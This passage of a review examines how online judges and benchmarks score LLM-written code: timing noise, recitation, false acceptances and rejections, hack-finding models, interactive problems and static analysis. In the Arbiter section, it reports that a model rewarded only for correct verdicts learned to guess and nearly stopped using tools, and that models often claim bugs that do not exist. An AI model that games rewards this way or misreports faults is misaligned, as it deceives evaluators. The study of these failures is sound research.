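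Coignion and colleagues found that LeetCode's running times were noisier than the ones they measured locally. When they timed known solutions repeatedly, the standard deviation was about 8.9% of the mean on LeetCode and 3.5% locally. The two sets of times also agreed poorly, with an average correlation of 0.28. On one problem, the local times fell into four distinct groups that LeetCode's times did not separate at all. Noise may explain part of the disagreement. They also suggest that their three large inputs tested speed more directly than LeetCode's official tests did.

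A more basic flaw was that the percentile depended on when a program was submitted. LeetCode compares each program with all earlier accepted submissions, so the thousands of programs Coignion and colleagues submitted changed the comparison. Copilot's programs had an average percentile of 77 at first, but 54 when they submitted the same programs again after testing all the other models. LeetCode also reported slightly lower memory use for the same programs as the year went on.

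The study also found signs that models were reciting known solutions. Coignion and colleagues had run some of the models on 300 older problems from among LeetCode's most popular, and success rates were about ten times as high as on the new problems. A search for the text of one older problem, "3Sum", found about 4,000 matches in public code on GitHub. Coignion and colleagues could not rule out that the new problems were also harder. Recitation affects measurements of speed too, because a model that copies a published solution also copies its efficiency.

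Among the programs kept for comparison, speed differed very little between models, by an average of 0.024 standard deviations. Models that solved a problem more often did not write noticeably faster programs for it. Temperature had almost no effect on average speed, though higher temperatures gave more varied speeds. However, only 24 of the 204 problems had enough correct programs for a useful comparison. Coignion and colleagues had also discarded about two programs for being too slow for every three they kept, so the comparison would not show any difference in how often models produced very slow programs.

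They also reported that the programs of one small model, CodeGen-6B-mono, were faster on average than 73% of submissions, most of which they assumed people had written. They advised caution because LeetCode doesn't disclose who the submitters are. LeetCode also accepted only 4.5% of the model's programs at its best temperature. *Performance Review on LLM for solving leetcode problems* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average percentile of 63 for OpenAI's o1-mini, a far stronger model. The two figures are probably not comparable, because the models solved different problems and LeetCode ranked them against different sets of submissions.

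### Ranking programs by speed

LeetCode's reported run times are precise enough to enforce a time limit but not to rank models by the speed of their code. In 2026, Rua and colleagues submitted each program to LeetCode five times. The longest reported time was typically 1.26 times the shortest, and 8.5 times in the worst case. Even the larger error could not make a program that needs 40 seconds pass a two-second limit. But the differences between models are often small. When Rua and colleagues timed programs from 13 recent models on their own machine, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the fastest code, and the other models' code took on average 1.14 to 1.61 times as long. The error in a single LeetCode reading can be as large as many of these differences.

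The evidence supports using time limits as a pass-or-fail test if the fast and slow methods differ widely in running time and at least one test triggers the slow method's worst case. It does not support ranking models by LeetCode's running times or percentiles.

Ranking programs by efficiency requires tighter control. Rua and colleagues ran one program at a time, repeated each timing seven times, and compared two programs only if they solved the same problem in the same language. This reduced the typical uncertainty to about 1.2%. *EffiBench-X* (2025) also got stable results from repeated runs in an isolated environment, where one model's overall score varied by about ±1.7%.

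With these controls, speed distinguished some models that had similar acceptance rates. LeetCode accepted more than 90% of the programs from 12 of the 13 models that Rua and colleagues tested. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest code, with no significant difference between them. Grok 4.6 wrote the slowest, although LeetCode accepted 98.4% of its programs. Peak memory did not distinguish the models, possibly because the language's runtime used most of the memory.

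Precise timing is still of little use if the inputs are too small. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks of code speed, two of them based on LeetCode. Each task came with an ordinary solution and a supposedly faster one. Le and colleagues ran both 30 times and found that the second was measurably faster in only 94 tasks, or 6%.

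They then read 308 of the pairs that showed no difference. In 99, the "faster" program contained no meaningful improvement, and in 15 of those it was identical to the ordinary one. The other 209 had changes that should have helped, but the tests showed no benefit. One program replaced three nested loops with two, but its tests used lists of at most six elements. When Le and colleagues had language models write more demanding tests, about a quarter of the 1,345 tasks they retested showed a significant difference.

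How efficient models' code looks beside human code depends on whose code it is compared with. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (Chen et al., 2025) reports that in EffiBench, a benchmark built from LeetCode problems, GPT-4's programs took on average 3.12 times as long to run as human-written reference solutions. Le and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of 20 models on 298 LeetCode problems that all of them had solved. The reference solutions averaged 74 milliseconds, while the models' averages ranged from 76 milliseconds for DeepSeek-V3 to 148 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review, describes a similar gap in EffiBench-X that was wider in Java, C++ and Go than in Python.

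These results can be consistent with the 73% that Coignion and colleagues reported, because a program can beat most LeetCode submissions and still be slower than a solution chosen as a good reference. Chen et al. note that weaker models often scored better on efficiency in EffiBench because they solved only the simpler problems. Rua and colleagues avoided this bias by comparing models only on problems that both had solved, but they included no human-written programs, so their results do not show whether the models of 2026 now write code as efficient as good human solutions.

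## Wrong programs that official tests accept

Researchers run accepted programs on new inputs to find out how many wrong ones the official tests missed. *Who Judges the Judge* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023) did this with 541,552 accepted programs for 939 problems. It found 3,440 bugs, and 43.4% of the problems had at least one accepted program that was wrong.

### Testing accepted programs with random inputs

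*TrickyBugs* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for wrong programs among AtCoder submissions, most of them made between 2016 and 2021. For each problem, the researchers wrote a generator that picks random values from the whole range the constraints allow, and used it to make 100 inputs. AtCoder had used about 28 tests on average for the problems where they found wrong programs.

The researchers also needed the right answer to each new input. They ran every accepted program on it and took the most common output as correct. This works only when each input has a single right answer, so they left out 48 problems that allow more than one. In each language, more than 95% of the programs agreed on at least 80% of the inputs that exposed a fault. They checked the rest of those inputs by hand.

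The 2024 paper also revises the count. Some of the C++ programs read variables before giving them a value, so their output could depend on the compiler's settings. The researchers adjusted those settings and dropped some of the programs. The table counts each bug as if it belonged to a different program.

| | Count in 2023 | Revised count in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 3,440 | 3,043 |
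| Share of the 541,552 accepted programs | 0.64% | 0.56% |
| Problems with a wrong program | about 407 | 324 |
| Share of the 939 problems | 43.4% | 34.5% |

The share of problems whose tests accepted at least one wrong program is far larger than the share of accepted programs that are wrong, because one wrong program is enough to count a problem and the average problem had 577 accepted programs. The share of problems would grow if the researchers examined more programs for each one. The chance that a given accepted program is wrong is closer to 0.6%.

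The wrong programs were also concentrated on some problems. If every accepted program had the same 0.64% chance of being wrong, about 97% of problems with 577 programs would have at least one wrong program. Only 43.4% did, and those problems had an average of eight or nine wrong programs each.

Both shares are probably too low, even after the revision. Random inputs rarely contain special cases, such as the lists on which the sum program that starts at zero fails. The method compares only outputs, so it does not detect programs that give right answers too slowly. It also misses any mistake that most of the accepted programs share. Liu, Han and colleagues argue that 100 inputs were enough for their method because the number of wrong programs found levelled off after about 95 inputs. However, only the last five inputs support that claim, and different kinds of input could still expose more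 wrong programs.

### Why tests can run every line and miss the fault

Programmers often judge a set of tests by how much of the program it exercises. Line coverage is the share of its lines that run in at least one test. Branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur during testing. Full branch coverage of an `if` statement requires its condition to be true at least once and false at least once. AtCoder's tests looked thorough by these measures. *Who Judges the Judge* reports that they reached full line coverage on 88.2% of the wrong programs and full branch coverage on 78.9%.

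The main part of the sum program that starts at zero shows how this can happen:

```cpp
long long best = 0;
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++) {
    std::cin >> x;
    if (largest + x > best) best = largest + x;
    if (x > largest) largest = x;
}
```

Every line runs on the list 3, 9, 4, 1. Both conditions are true for 9 and false for 1, and only the first is true for 4. This one test therefore gives full line and branch coverage, and the program prints the right answer, 13. The fault is in the first line, which runs every time but causes a wrong answer only when every sum is negative.

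The mutation score is a stricter measure. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on all of them. The score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test, so it measures whether the tests detect changes in the code as well as whether they run it.

Suppose a tool changes the starting value of `best` from 0 to 1. The list 3, 9, 4, 1 does not expose this mutant, which still prints 13. The list 5, −5 does, because the mutant prints 1 and the right answer is 0. The original program passes both tests. If the tool changes the starting value to −1 instead, only a list whose sums are all negative can distinguish the mutant from the original, and the original would fail on that list. Whether the tests get a perfect mutation score can therefore depend on which changes the tool makes.

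On AtCoder, 32.5% of the wrong programs had a perfect mutation score. About two thirds had a surviving mutant that could have prompted someone to add tests, while only 11.8% had a line that never ran. These figures fit the view, given in a guide from Virginia Tech, that mutation scores are more closely related to the detection of real faults than coverage is. But they cover only wrong programs that the tests accepted. Judging how useful a surviving mutant is as a warning would also require knowing how often correct programs have one.

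### Hacks by other users

Someone who reads a program can look for its particular weakness, which random inputs may never trigger. In Codeforces contests, after a program has passed the tests, another contestant can try to "hack" it by submitting a valid input on which it fails. A successful hack earns points, and a failed attempt loses them.

*Codehacks* gathered the records of these attempts up to November 2024. About two in five succeeded, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It counts 393,382 successes among 1,002,339 attempts, which is 39.2%, yet gives the success rate as 42.1% and 39.2% as the share of attempts that failed to break a program. Swapped labels would not explain its breakdown of the successes, which also adds up to 42.1%: 31.4% of attempts caused wrong answers, 9.1% made programs exceed the time limit and 1.6% caused other failures. The paper does not explain the difference.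 The count of successes is probably right, because subtracting the 104,765 hacks with incomplete inputs leaves exactly the 288,617 in the dataset.

This does not mean that two in five accepted programs are wrong, because contestants lose points for failed hacks and so have reason to choose programs that look faulty. An ordinary Codeforces contest also runs only preliminary tests until it ends, so the full official tests would have caught some of the hacked programs anyway.

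The records show which faults get past the tests used during a contest. About three quarters of the successful hacks caused a wrong answer, and more than a fifth made the program run out of time. Slow programs are probably less common in the published dataset, because Codeforces shortens long inputs in its records and the researchers left out hacks with shortened inputs. Of all hack attempts, 15.4% broke the constraints, so even people trying to write a valid input often failed.

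Some judges use hacks to improve their tests. When a hack succeeds on the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese platform, UOJ adds the input to its tests and rejudges every program that had full marks. One user's discovery can therefore expose the same fault in many older programs. CSES, another online judge, has an administrator check each hack first. CSES asks for a small input if the program has a logical error and a maximum-size input if the program is too slow.

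### Language models that look for hacks

*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces UOJ-Bench, a benchmark built from UOJ's records. One part contains 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests before a user hacked them. A language model receives the problem and the program, and must write a script that prints a valid input on which the program fails. With one attempt at each program, Google's Gemini 3 Pro broke 44% of them. It broke 61% of the programs in an easier set, where the standard tests had caught the faults. With 100 attempts at each of 100 hacked programs, it broke 93.

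The researchers then looked for unreported faults in 5,060 programs that still had full marks on UOJ's current tests, which include tests added after earlier hacks. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, broke more than 10% of these programs over repeated attempts. The share varied widely between problems. It was above 5% on around 30 problems, and above 10% on around 20 of those.

A new input could make programs fail because the input or the reference solution is faulty. UOJ ran the reference solution and all previously accepted programs on each successful hack. If the reference solution and most of the programs had failed, an administrator would have investigated. If only a few programs failed, the researchers counted those failures as real.

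Deng and colleagues, who found the needlessly slow USACO program, set their models a harder task, in which the model has to decide whether a program is correct before looking for a way to break it. The model can run code but has no access to the official tests, the reference solution, the validator or the checker. It returns a verdict and an explanation and, if it rejects the program, usually a script that prints one input. A separate judge checks that the input meets the constraints and runs both the program and the reference solution on it.

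To test this ability, the researchers built USACO-Judge from 39 problems in USACO's 2026 contests. It contains 900 C++ programs by five language models and five people. One third of the programs passed the official tests, so a model cannot score well by rejecting every program. USACO publishes its tests and solutions but not its validators, so the researchers had one written for each problem. They also wrote checkers for the six problems that needed them.

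They then trained a model called Arbiter. In an early trial, they rewarded a model only for giving the right verdict. Since 85% of the training programs were wrong, the model could do well by guessing, and its average number of tool calls per program fell from 4.9 to less than one. For Arbiter, they therefore made three quarters of the reward for a rejection depend on whether the model's input broke the program.

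The model broke 40.61% of the wrong programs in USACO-Judge and UOJ-Bench combined before training, and 62.67% afterwards. On the wrong UOJ programs that the standard tests had accepted, its rate rose from 31% to 51%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke 77% of those programs without using tools.

Requiring a working input matters because models often report faults that aren't there. Three programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's explanations and found 37 that claimed a bug in a program with full marks but had no valid input to support the claim. Models also struggle to give correct expected answers for tests. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Tricky Bugs* (2024) reports that when researchers asked a model directly for test inputs with expected answers, precision could be as low as 6.3% in complex cases. This is why both UOJ and USACO-Judge rely on a reference solution.

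Cost has limited the use of such searches. In June 2026, Xu and colleagues estimated that 20,000 attempts at one program would cost about $1, so checking UOJ's roughly 100,000 submissions a year would cost $100,000, compared with less than $500 for ordinary judging. By October, Deng and colleagues put the cost of one Arbiter review at $0.0045, or $450 for 100,000 programs, which makes routine checking look much more affordable. However, that figure covers only the text the model writes, not the text it reads or the code it runs, and a single review misses about half of the faults in the hacked UOJ programs.

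### What the tests lacked

Arbiter also found a fault in a USACO program with full marks, using a 14-byte input. The problem, *Min Max Subarrays II*, gives conditions on parts of an array, such as "the smallest of these elements is 0", and asks for an array that meets them all. The program stored the required minimum for each position in a list initially filled with zeros. It later treated a zero as meaning that the position had no such condition, although zero was also a permitted minimum.

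Arbiter's input described an array with one element, whose minimum had to be 0. The array containing just 0 is a valid answer. But the program used 0 to mean that no minimum was set, so it ignored the condition and printed −1, as if no array would work. Using a marker that could never be a real minimum would have avoided the mistake.

This program and the sum program that starts at zero passed because the tests lacked a boundary case. Other programs pass because no test triggers their slowest behaviour, or because they contain a mistake the setter did not foresee. The table gives an example of each.

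| What the tests lacked | Program that passes | Input that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A boundary case | Uses zero both as a minimum and as "no condition" | One element whose minimum must be 0 |
| A worst case for running time | Runs a needless loop over each group of identical cows | 200,000 identical cows |
| A test for an unforeseen mistake | Divides by a value that can be zero | A graph that makes this value zero |

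The last program, from UOJ, is for a graph problem in which all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 998,244,353. To save time, the program merges many edges into one and later divides by a number built up from them. If that number is a multiple of 998,244,353, its remainder is zero and the division is undefined. A user found an input that causes this, but Gemini 3 Pro failed to do so in 100 attempts. Xu and colleagues explain that such inputs are extremely rare and depend on exactly how the program merges the edges.

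Setters can anticipate many boundary cases by reading the constraints. If a minimum can be zero, at least one test should include a zero. But setters can't tell from the constraints that someone will merge edges and then divide by the result. To test for that, they would have to think of the same method or see the program. More careful preparation can therefore reduce false acceptances, but hacks can also expose mistakes that nobody anticipated.

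Judges leave some gaps in their tests on purpose. CSES asks users not to send certain hacks against programs that use hashing. Hashing turns text into a number so that a program can compare texts quickly. Two different texts can produce the same number, and someone who knows the constants in a program may be able to construct such a pair. CSES considers it unreasonable to add tests for so many possible constants, so it accepts some programs that users could break.

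### How much these errors change a score

If false acceptances are as rare as the AtCoder study found, they hardly affect a model's average success rate. Suppose a judge accepts half of a model's programs, and 0.6% of those are wrong. The true success rate is then 49.7% instead of 50%, a difference too small to affect most comparisons between models.

UOJ's results suggest a larger error, but the 5,060 programs were not typical. The researchers had deliberately taken more programs from problems with many past hacks. They therefore repeated the experiment on 4,854 accepted programs chosen uniformly at random:

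| Sample of UOJ programs | Programs | Broken within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| More from problems with many hacks | 5,060 | 269 (5.3%) |
| Uniformly random | 4,854 | 200 (4.1%) |

The selection raised the rate somewhat, but most of the effect remained. If 4.1% of accepted programs are wrong, an acceptance rate of 50% falls to 47.9%. This difference matters when two models have similar scores, unless both benefit equally from the gaps in the tests.

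The rate on UOJ is more than six times the rate on AtCoder, but this does not prove that UOJ's tests are weaker, because the programs were checked differently. On UOJ, a model read each program and looked for its particular fault, including slow code, while on AtCoder the researchers gave every program for a problem the same 100 random inputs. UOJ also has many extremely hard problems, which may make subtle mistakes more likely. The true rate on UOJ is probably higher than 4.1%, because on the sample with more hacked problems, the rate rose from 5.3% after ten attempts to over 10% after further attempts.

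The rate also varies widely between problems. On the 20 or so UOJ problems where GPT-OSS-120B broke more than a tenth of the programs, acceptance is much weaker evidence of correctness than on the others. Several problems with weak tests may have little effect on the results of a benchmark with hundreds of problems, but they could make one with a few dozen more misleading.

### Programs written by models

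Both the AtCoder study and UOJ-Bench measured false acceptances among programs that people had submitted. The rates may not carry over to programs written by language models, even if the judge uses the same tests. One reason is that the share of accepted programs that are wrong depends on how many wrong programs the judge receives. Let p be the share of submitted programs that are correct, and e the chance that a wrong program passes. If the judge accepts every correct program, then

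share of accepted programs that are wrong = (1 − p)e / (p + (1 − p)e)

Suppose the tests catch 98% of wrong programs, so that e is 2%:

| Correct programs among those submitted | Accepted programs that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 15.3% |

With the same tests, an accepted program from a weak model is far more likely to be wrong than one from a strong model. Likewise, a single model's accepted programs are far more likely to be wrong on hard problems than on easy ones. So neither the 0.6% from AtCoder nor the 4.1% from UOJ can serve as a fixed correction to a model's score.

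The chance that a wrong program passes may also differ between people and models. Problem setters choose tests with human mistakes in mind, and models may make different ones. GPT-3.5's wrong programs often used an algorithm that did not fit the problem, which a few ordinary tests would usually catch. The strongest models of 2026 submit fewer wrong programs, but those that remain may contain subtler faults that are harder to catch, so it is hard to predict whether false acceptances become more or less common as models improve.

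Models write some programs that pass their tests but are wrong. The work on detecting tricky bugs used 151 such programs by models and 366 by people. Researchers had collected these programs because they were faulty, so the numbers do not measure how often models produce them. USACO-Judge includes programs by both models and people, but its main results do not separate the two groups.

Model-written programs may also face fewer checks than human ones. *Codehacks* notes that when DeepMind evaluated AlphaCode on Codeforces contests, contestants could hack each other's programs but had no opportunity to hack AlphaCode's. A direct comparison would search for hacks in accepted programs by models and by people for the same problems, with the same number of attempts for each group.

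## Correct programs that a judge rejects

When a judge rejects a correct program, the model that wrote it looks worse than it is. The cause can be the way the judge compares outputs, a bad test input or a mistake in the reference solution. A sound algorithm can also fail because the program is written in a slow language or uses the wrong function name.

### One stored answer for several valid outputs

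Take the version of the sum problem that asks for the positions of the two elements, in any order. For the list 9, 4, 4, the largest sum is 13, and the valid outputs are "1 2", "2 1", "1 3" and "3 1". If the reference solution printed "1 2", a judge that compares text rejects the other three. The checker described in the first section accepts all four:

```cpp
std::string check(const std::vector<long long>& a, int i, int j, long long best) {
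    int n = a.size();
    if (i < 1 || i > n || j < 1 || j > n || i == j) return "wrong answer";
    long long sum = a[i - 1] + a[j - 1];
    if (sum < best) return "wrong answer";
    if (sum > best) return "judging failure";   // better than the reference solution
    return "accepted";
}
```

Here `a` is the list, `i` and `j` are the positions that the program printed, and `best` is the reference solution's sum.

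Decimal answers cause a similar problem. A program may print one third as 0.333333 or 0.3333333333, so *AutoCode* describes checkers that allow a small error, such as 10^−6. Checkers can also be too strict and reject a valid output because it differs from the stored one. *CodeHacker* looks for checkers with this fault. The checker above would have it if it required `i` to be smaller than `j`.

Official judges normally have a checker wherever a problem needs one, so this kind of false rejection arises mainly when researchers copy the inputs and answers to their own machines without the checker. *ScaleBox* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) used a language model to classify 34,757 Python problems, and the model marked 14.6% as needing a checker. About four fifths of the marked problems allow several outputs, and the rest need a numerical tolerance. Exact comparison rejected 59% of the reference solutions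 to the marked problems.

The 14.6% is lower than Quan and colleagues' estimate of 30% for Codeforces. In the AlphaCode paper, Li and colleagues estimated the share at a quarter for one part of CodeContests, their dataset of contest problems. They had no checkers, so they treated the most common output among human solutions as the only correct one.

### Inputs that break the constraints

Every valid input to the sum problem has at least two numbers. Suppose a faulty test contains only the number 7. The correct program from the first section never enters its loop and prints −4000000000. A program that sorts the list and adds the last two elements reads outside the list, so it may crash or print nonsense. Both programs are right on every valid input, but at least one will fail this test, whatever the stored answer is.

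Official judges sometimes have tests that break the problem's specification. The University of Waterloo withdrew five such inputs for one problem after a contest. It then retested every submission without them, and no verdict changed, because each program that had failed on a bad input also failed in the same way on a good one.

Invalid inputs are a greater risk when researchers generate tests without a validator. A program generated many of the tests in CodeContests by changing existing inputs. According to *Large Language Monkeys*, some of the changed inputs broke the constraints, such as by including a zero where the problem specified a positive integer.

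In that paper, the researchers also ran each CodeContests problem's tests on the solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with Python solutions, 35 (29%) had "correct" solutions that failed. The paper attributes these failures to the invalid inputs and the missing checkers, but does not count the two separately.

The 29% is a share of problems, not the share of correct programs that the tests reject. Some of the failing solutions may have been wrong, since the original platforms accept some faulty programs. Even so, a benchmark with this many doubtful problems can give a misleading score.

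Rejecting correct programs can also exaggerate the benefit of sampling many programs. Suppose a model always solves a problem correctly, but only one program in ten happens to print the judge's stored outputs. Its pass@1 is 10%, its pass@10 is 65%, and its pass@100 is over 99.9%. The model seems to need many attempts, although its first program was already correct.

### Wrong reference solutions

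A mistake in the reference solution can make the official judge reject correct programs. This appears to have happened in November 2025 at the ICPC's East Central North America (ECNA) regional contest. The disputed problem, *But I Want to Win*, is about an election held in rounds. In each round, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, along with any tied for last, and their votes go to the remaining candidates. The task is to direct those votes so that the runner-up gets a majority in as few rounds as possible.

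*A Few Afterthoughts of ECNA 2025* (2025), by a proctor at the contest, includes a program that the judge accepted. The program gives the runner-up the votes of the weakest candidate, then those of the next weakest, and counts one round for each. One team sent the judges a counterexample in which the candidates have 3, 7, 8, 9, 80 and 100 votes. The runner-up has 80 of the 207 votes and needs 104.

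| Round | What the accepted program does | What the team proposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives the runner-up 3 votes, for a total of 83 | Gives 2 of the 3 votes to the candidate with 7 and 1 to the candidate with 8, so that three candidates have 9 |
| 2 | Adds 7 votes, for a total of 90 | Eliminates all three and gives the runner-up their 27 votes, for a total of 107 |
| 3 | Adds 8 votes, for a total of 98 | – |
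| 4 | Adds 9 votes, for a total of 107 | – |

The program prints 4, but the right answer is 2. One round is not enough because it can bring the runner-up to at most 83. The mistake was to assume that the votes should always go to the runner-up and that only one candidate leaves per round. Giving votes to weak candidates can create a tie that eliminates several at once.

The proctor writes that two top MIT teams did very badly on the problem while other teams passed on their first attempt. One would expect this if the official answers contained the same mistake. The proctor believes the judges later rejudged the problem and accepted almost every solution. If so, the final verdicts on it hardly distinguish right programs from wrong ones. ICPC's *Solutions and Judges' Data for the 2025 East Division Regional Contests* (2025) offers the judges' solutions and tests for download, so researchers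 can copy any remaining mistakes into a benchmark along with the data.

A similar mistake occurred in the 2025–2026 finals of NERC, the ICPC contest for northern Eurasia. In *Battle of Arrays*, two players take turns subtracting one of their own numbers from one of their opponent's, and a number that reaches zero or less disappears. The reference solution always subtracted the player's largest number from the opponent's largest. A Codeforces user, nkamzabek, posted a counterexample that a GPT model had found, and another user replied with a simpler one, in which the first player has 10 and 11 and the opponent has 14 and 15. The first player loses after subtracting 11 from 15 but can win by subtracting 11 from 14.

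Codeforces then changed the problem statement so that players must attack the largest number, which makes the reference solution correct. But the contest's PDF still has the original wording. A benchmark that paired this wording with the official answers would reject a program that solved the problem as stated.

Having several people write reference solutions does not help if they all believe the same false shortcut. The NERC problem was the second most solved in the contest, so many contestants believed the shortcut too. In a Codeforces discussion started by mazihang2022, setters recommend running the reference solution on thousands of small inputs and comparing its answers with those of a slow program that tries every possibility. This could have caught both mistakes, since the counterexamples have only four and six numbers. The setters say wrong reference solutions are rare but give no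 rate.

### Leaving out problems with several answers

Many benchmarks leave out every problem that requires a checker. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) excludes problems with several correct answers and those that ask for a data structure. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, did the same for TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of how well models write tests. They also ran ten correct solutions to each remaining problem and required identical outputs. The usual reason for excluding such problems, given in *OJBench*, is that their checkers are often unavailable and hard to write.

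Excluding problems with more than one correct answer removes a source of false rejections, but it also removes tasks that require a program to construct something that meets a set of conditions. For example, TestCase-Eval excludes *Kevin and Geometry*, in which the program receives a list of stick lengths and must find any four that form a symmetrical trapezoid. A score without such problems provides little evidence of a model's ability to solve them. Researchers also cannot fairly compare the score with human contest results, because the contestants faced the full set of problems.

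The excluded problems can also be useful in training, where a model gets a reward for each program that passes. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,200 problems whose reference solutions had failed exact comparison. Its score on one version of LiveCodeBench rose from 25.1% to 27.2% when they rewarded exact matches, and to 33.2% when they used checkers. LiveCodeBench leaves out problems with several correct answers, so the more accurate rewards also helped on problems with only one. With a larger training set, in which only about a tenth of the problems needed a checker, the advantage of using checkers shrank to one percentage point.

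### Problems in which the program questions the judge

Benchmarks often leave out interactive problems as well, as *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) does. In these problems, the program starts without the full input and has to learn about it by sending queries to an interactor, a program on the judge's side that answers them. The problem limits the number of queries.

For example, the judge may hide a list of eight zeros and ones and ask for the position of the third zero. The program may ask for the sum of any stretch of the list. Suppose the list is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The first four elements sum to 2, so they contain two zeros, and the third must come later. The first six sum to 4, so they also contain two. The first seven sum to 4 as well, so they contain three, and the answer is position 7. This takes three questions, whereas asking about each position in turn would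 take seven. If the judge allows only three questions, it rejects the slower method even though that method finds the right position.

Comparing outputs cannot judge a solution to an interactive problem, because each answer the program receives depends on what it asked. For *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 interactive problems, 220 of them from Codeforces, and built an interactor for each, a program that answers the solution's queries, so that researchers could run the problems on their own machines. They checked the interactors against programs whose official verdicts they knew. The strongest models they tested, both from late 2025, were Gemini 3 Pro (55% pass@1) and GPT-5.2 (54%).

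To find out how much of the difficulty came from having to ask questions, they gave models the hidden data at the start on 150 of the problems:

| Model | Pass@1 with the data hidden | Pass@1 with the data given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.1% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 31.3% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 5.6% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-14B without reasoning | 1.1% | 18.0% |

The two versions of Qwen3-14B changed places, so leaving out interactive problems can affect which model ranks higher, as well as their scores.

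A program with a good strategy can also fail an interactive problem by not sending its output in time. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it, so they must "flush" each question, which means sending it immediately. Otherwise, the interactor waits for the question while the program waits for the answer. ICPC warns that the verdict will then be "time limit exceeded", even if the algorithm is fast. Of GPT-5.2's failures on InteractBench, 61% were wrong answers, 16% were violations of the rules for exchanging messages, and 10% were due to asking too many questions.

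### Slow languages and wrong function names

A program can use the intended algorithm and still run out of time because it is written in Python. Whether this is a false rejection depends on what the researcher wants to measure. The program did exceed the stated limit, so the verdict is misleading only if it is taken as evidence about the algorithm. Official judges and copied tests both have this problem, and it is worse if researchers require Python but keep a time limit that the problem setter chose for C++.

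Quan and colleagues found that models did better in C++ on Codeforces. But when Li, Shen and colleagues relaxed the limits for Python and Java, GPT-5.2 scored 54% in C++, 55% in Python and 56% in Java. The two experiments used different models and problems, so the limits may not be the only reason their results differ.

Judges that call a function, as LeetCode does, also reject a program whose function has the wrong name or parameters. Researchers disagree about whether a model should lose credit for this. Some argue that it should, because the signature is part of the task. They argue that other code has to call the function, that a person who got the name wrong would receive the same verdict, and that a model that ignores a stated requirement has made a mistake. This argument is strongest when the prompt includes the platform's template, as it does in LiveCodeBench's LeetCode problems.

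The opposing view is that researchers use these problems to measure whether a model can find and implement an algorithm, which is a separate ability from following the judge's format. A wrong function name takes seconds to fix, and Codeforces would not reject a program for it. Results on interactive problems give some support for separating the two abilities. An input and output template raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score in Python from 6.0% to 13.1%, although it did not help every model. Over five rounds of feedback, the share of problems on which GPT-5.2 broke the message rules fell from about 6.5% to 1.2%, while the share with wrong answers fell proportionally much less, from about 29% to 20%.

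If the prompt gives the signature, it makes sense to count a program with the wrong function name as a failure, because it did not follow the prompt, but if the prompt omits the signature, the researcher is at fault. In either case, researchers can correct the name, resubmit the program to see whether its logic was right, and report both results. For example, if GPT-3.5 copied the name `minOperations` along with the solution to an older problem, correcting the name would not have fixed its program. Wrong names usually have little effect on the overall score. In the 2023 study of GPT-3.5 on LeetCode, 25 of the 3,640 programs, or 0.7%, had the wrong function name.

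## Judge verdicts compared with static analysis

A judge finds only the faults that show up when a program runs on the stored tests. Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can find faults that no test triggers. It also covers security and maintainability, which a verdict does not measure. But an analyser has no expected outputs to check against, so it misses many of the faults that a judge catches.

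### How an analyser finds faults

Some analysers compare code with a list of patterns. For example, Flake8, a Python tool, reports variables that a program sets but never uses. It can do this without any information about the program's purpose.

Others follow the paths that a program could take. The Clang static analyzer, a free tool for C and related languages, works this way. The C function below solves the sum problem by copying the list, sorting the copy and adding the last two numbers. (The short function `compare`, not shown, tells `qsort` which of two numbers is smaller.)

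```c
long long largestPairSum(int *nums, int numsSize) {
    int *copy = malloc(numsSize * sizeof(int));
    memcpy(copy, nums, numsSize * sizeof(int));
    qsort(copy, numsSize, sizeof(int), compare);
    return (long long)copy[numsSize - 1] + copy[numsSize - 2];
}
```

The function returns the right answer for every valid list, so a judge would accept it. An analyser treats `numsSize` as an unknown integer, not the length of a particular list, and looks for values that would make some operation go wrong. One such value is −1, which the computer converts to a huge positive number, so the function requests about 18 quintillion bytes of memory.

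If the function began with `if (numsSize < 2) return 0;`, the analyser would consider two paths. The function returns at once on the first, and on the second `numsSize` is at least 2, so the amount of memory requested can no longer be negative. Twenty decisions in a row can produce about a million paths, and a loop may run any number of times. Analysers therefore stop searching at some point and may miss faults on the paths they skip.

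An analyser could raise at least three objections to the function, none of which matters on the judge:

| Objection | When it causes trouble | Why the judge never sees it |
|---|---|---|
| The function does not check the size it requests | `numsSize` is negative | The constraints require at least two numbers |
| It does not check whether `malloc` succeeded | The computer has run out of memory | The copy takes up at most 800 kilobytes |
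| It never frees the copy | A long-running program calls it many times | The program soon ends, which frees the memory |

A static analyser would probably not flag the sum program that starts `best` at 0, because zero is an ordinary starting value and only the problem statement makes it wrong. Formal verification can catch such a mistake by trying to prove that the program meets a written specification, but a general-purpose analyser has no specification for the problem.

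### GPT-4o's C programs on LeetCode

Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024), in *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, evaluated the same programs with both LeetCode's judge and static analysis. They gave GPT-4o the descriptions of 202 LeetCode problems, asked for solutions in C and submitted them to LeetCode. For comparison, they used human solutions from a public collection that includes only programs LeetCode has accepted.

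LeetCode accepted 177 of GPT-4o's programs (87.6%) and rejected 25:

| Verdict | Programs | Details |
|---|---|---|
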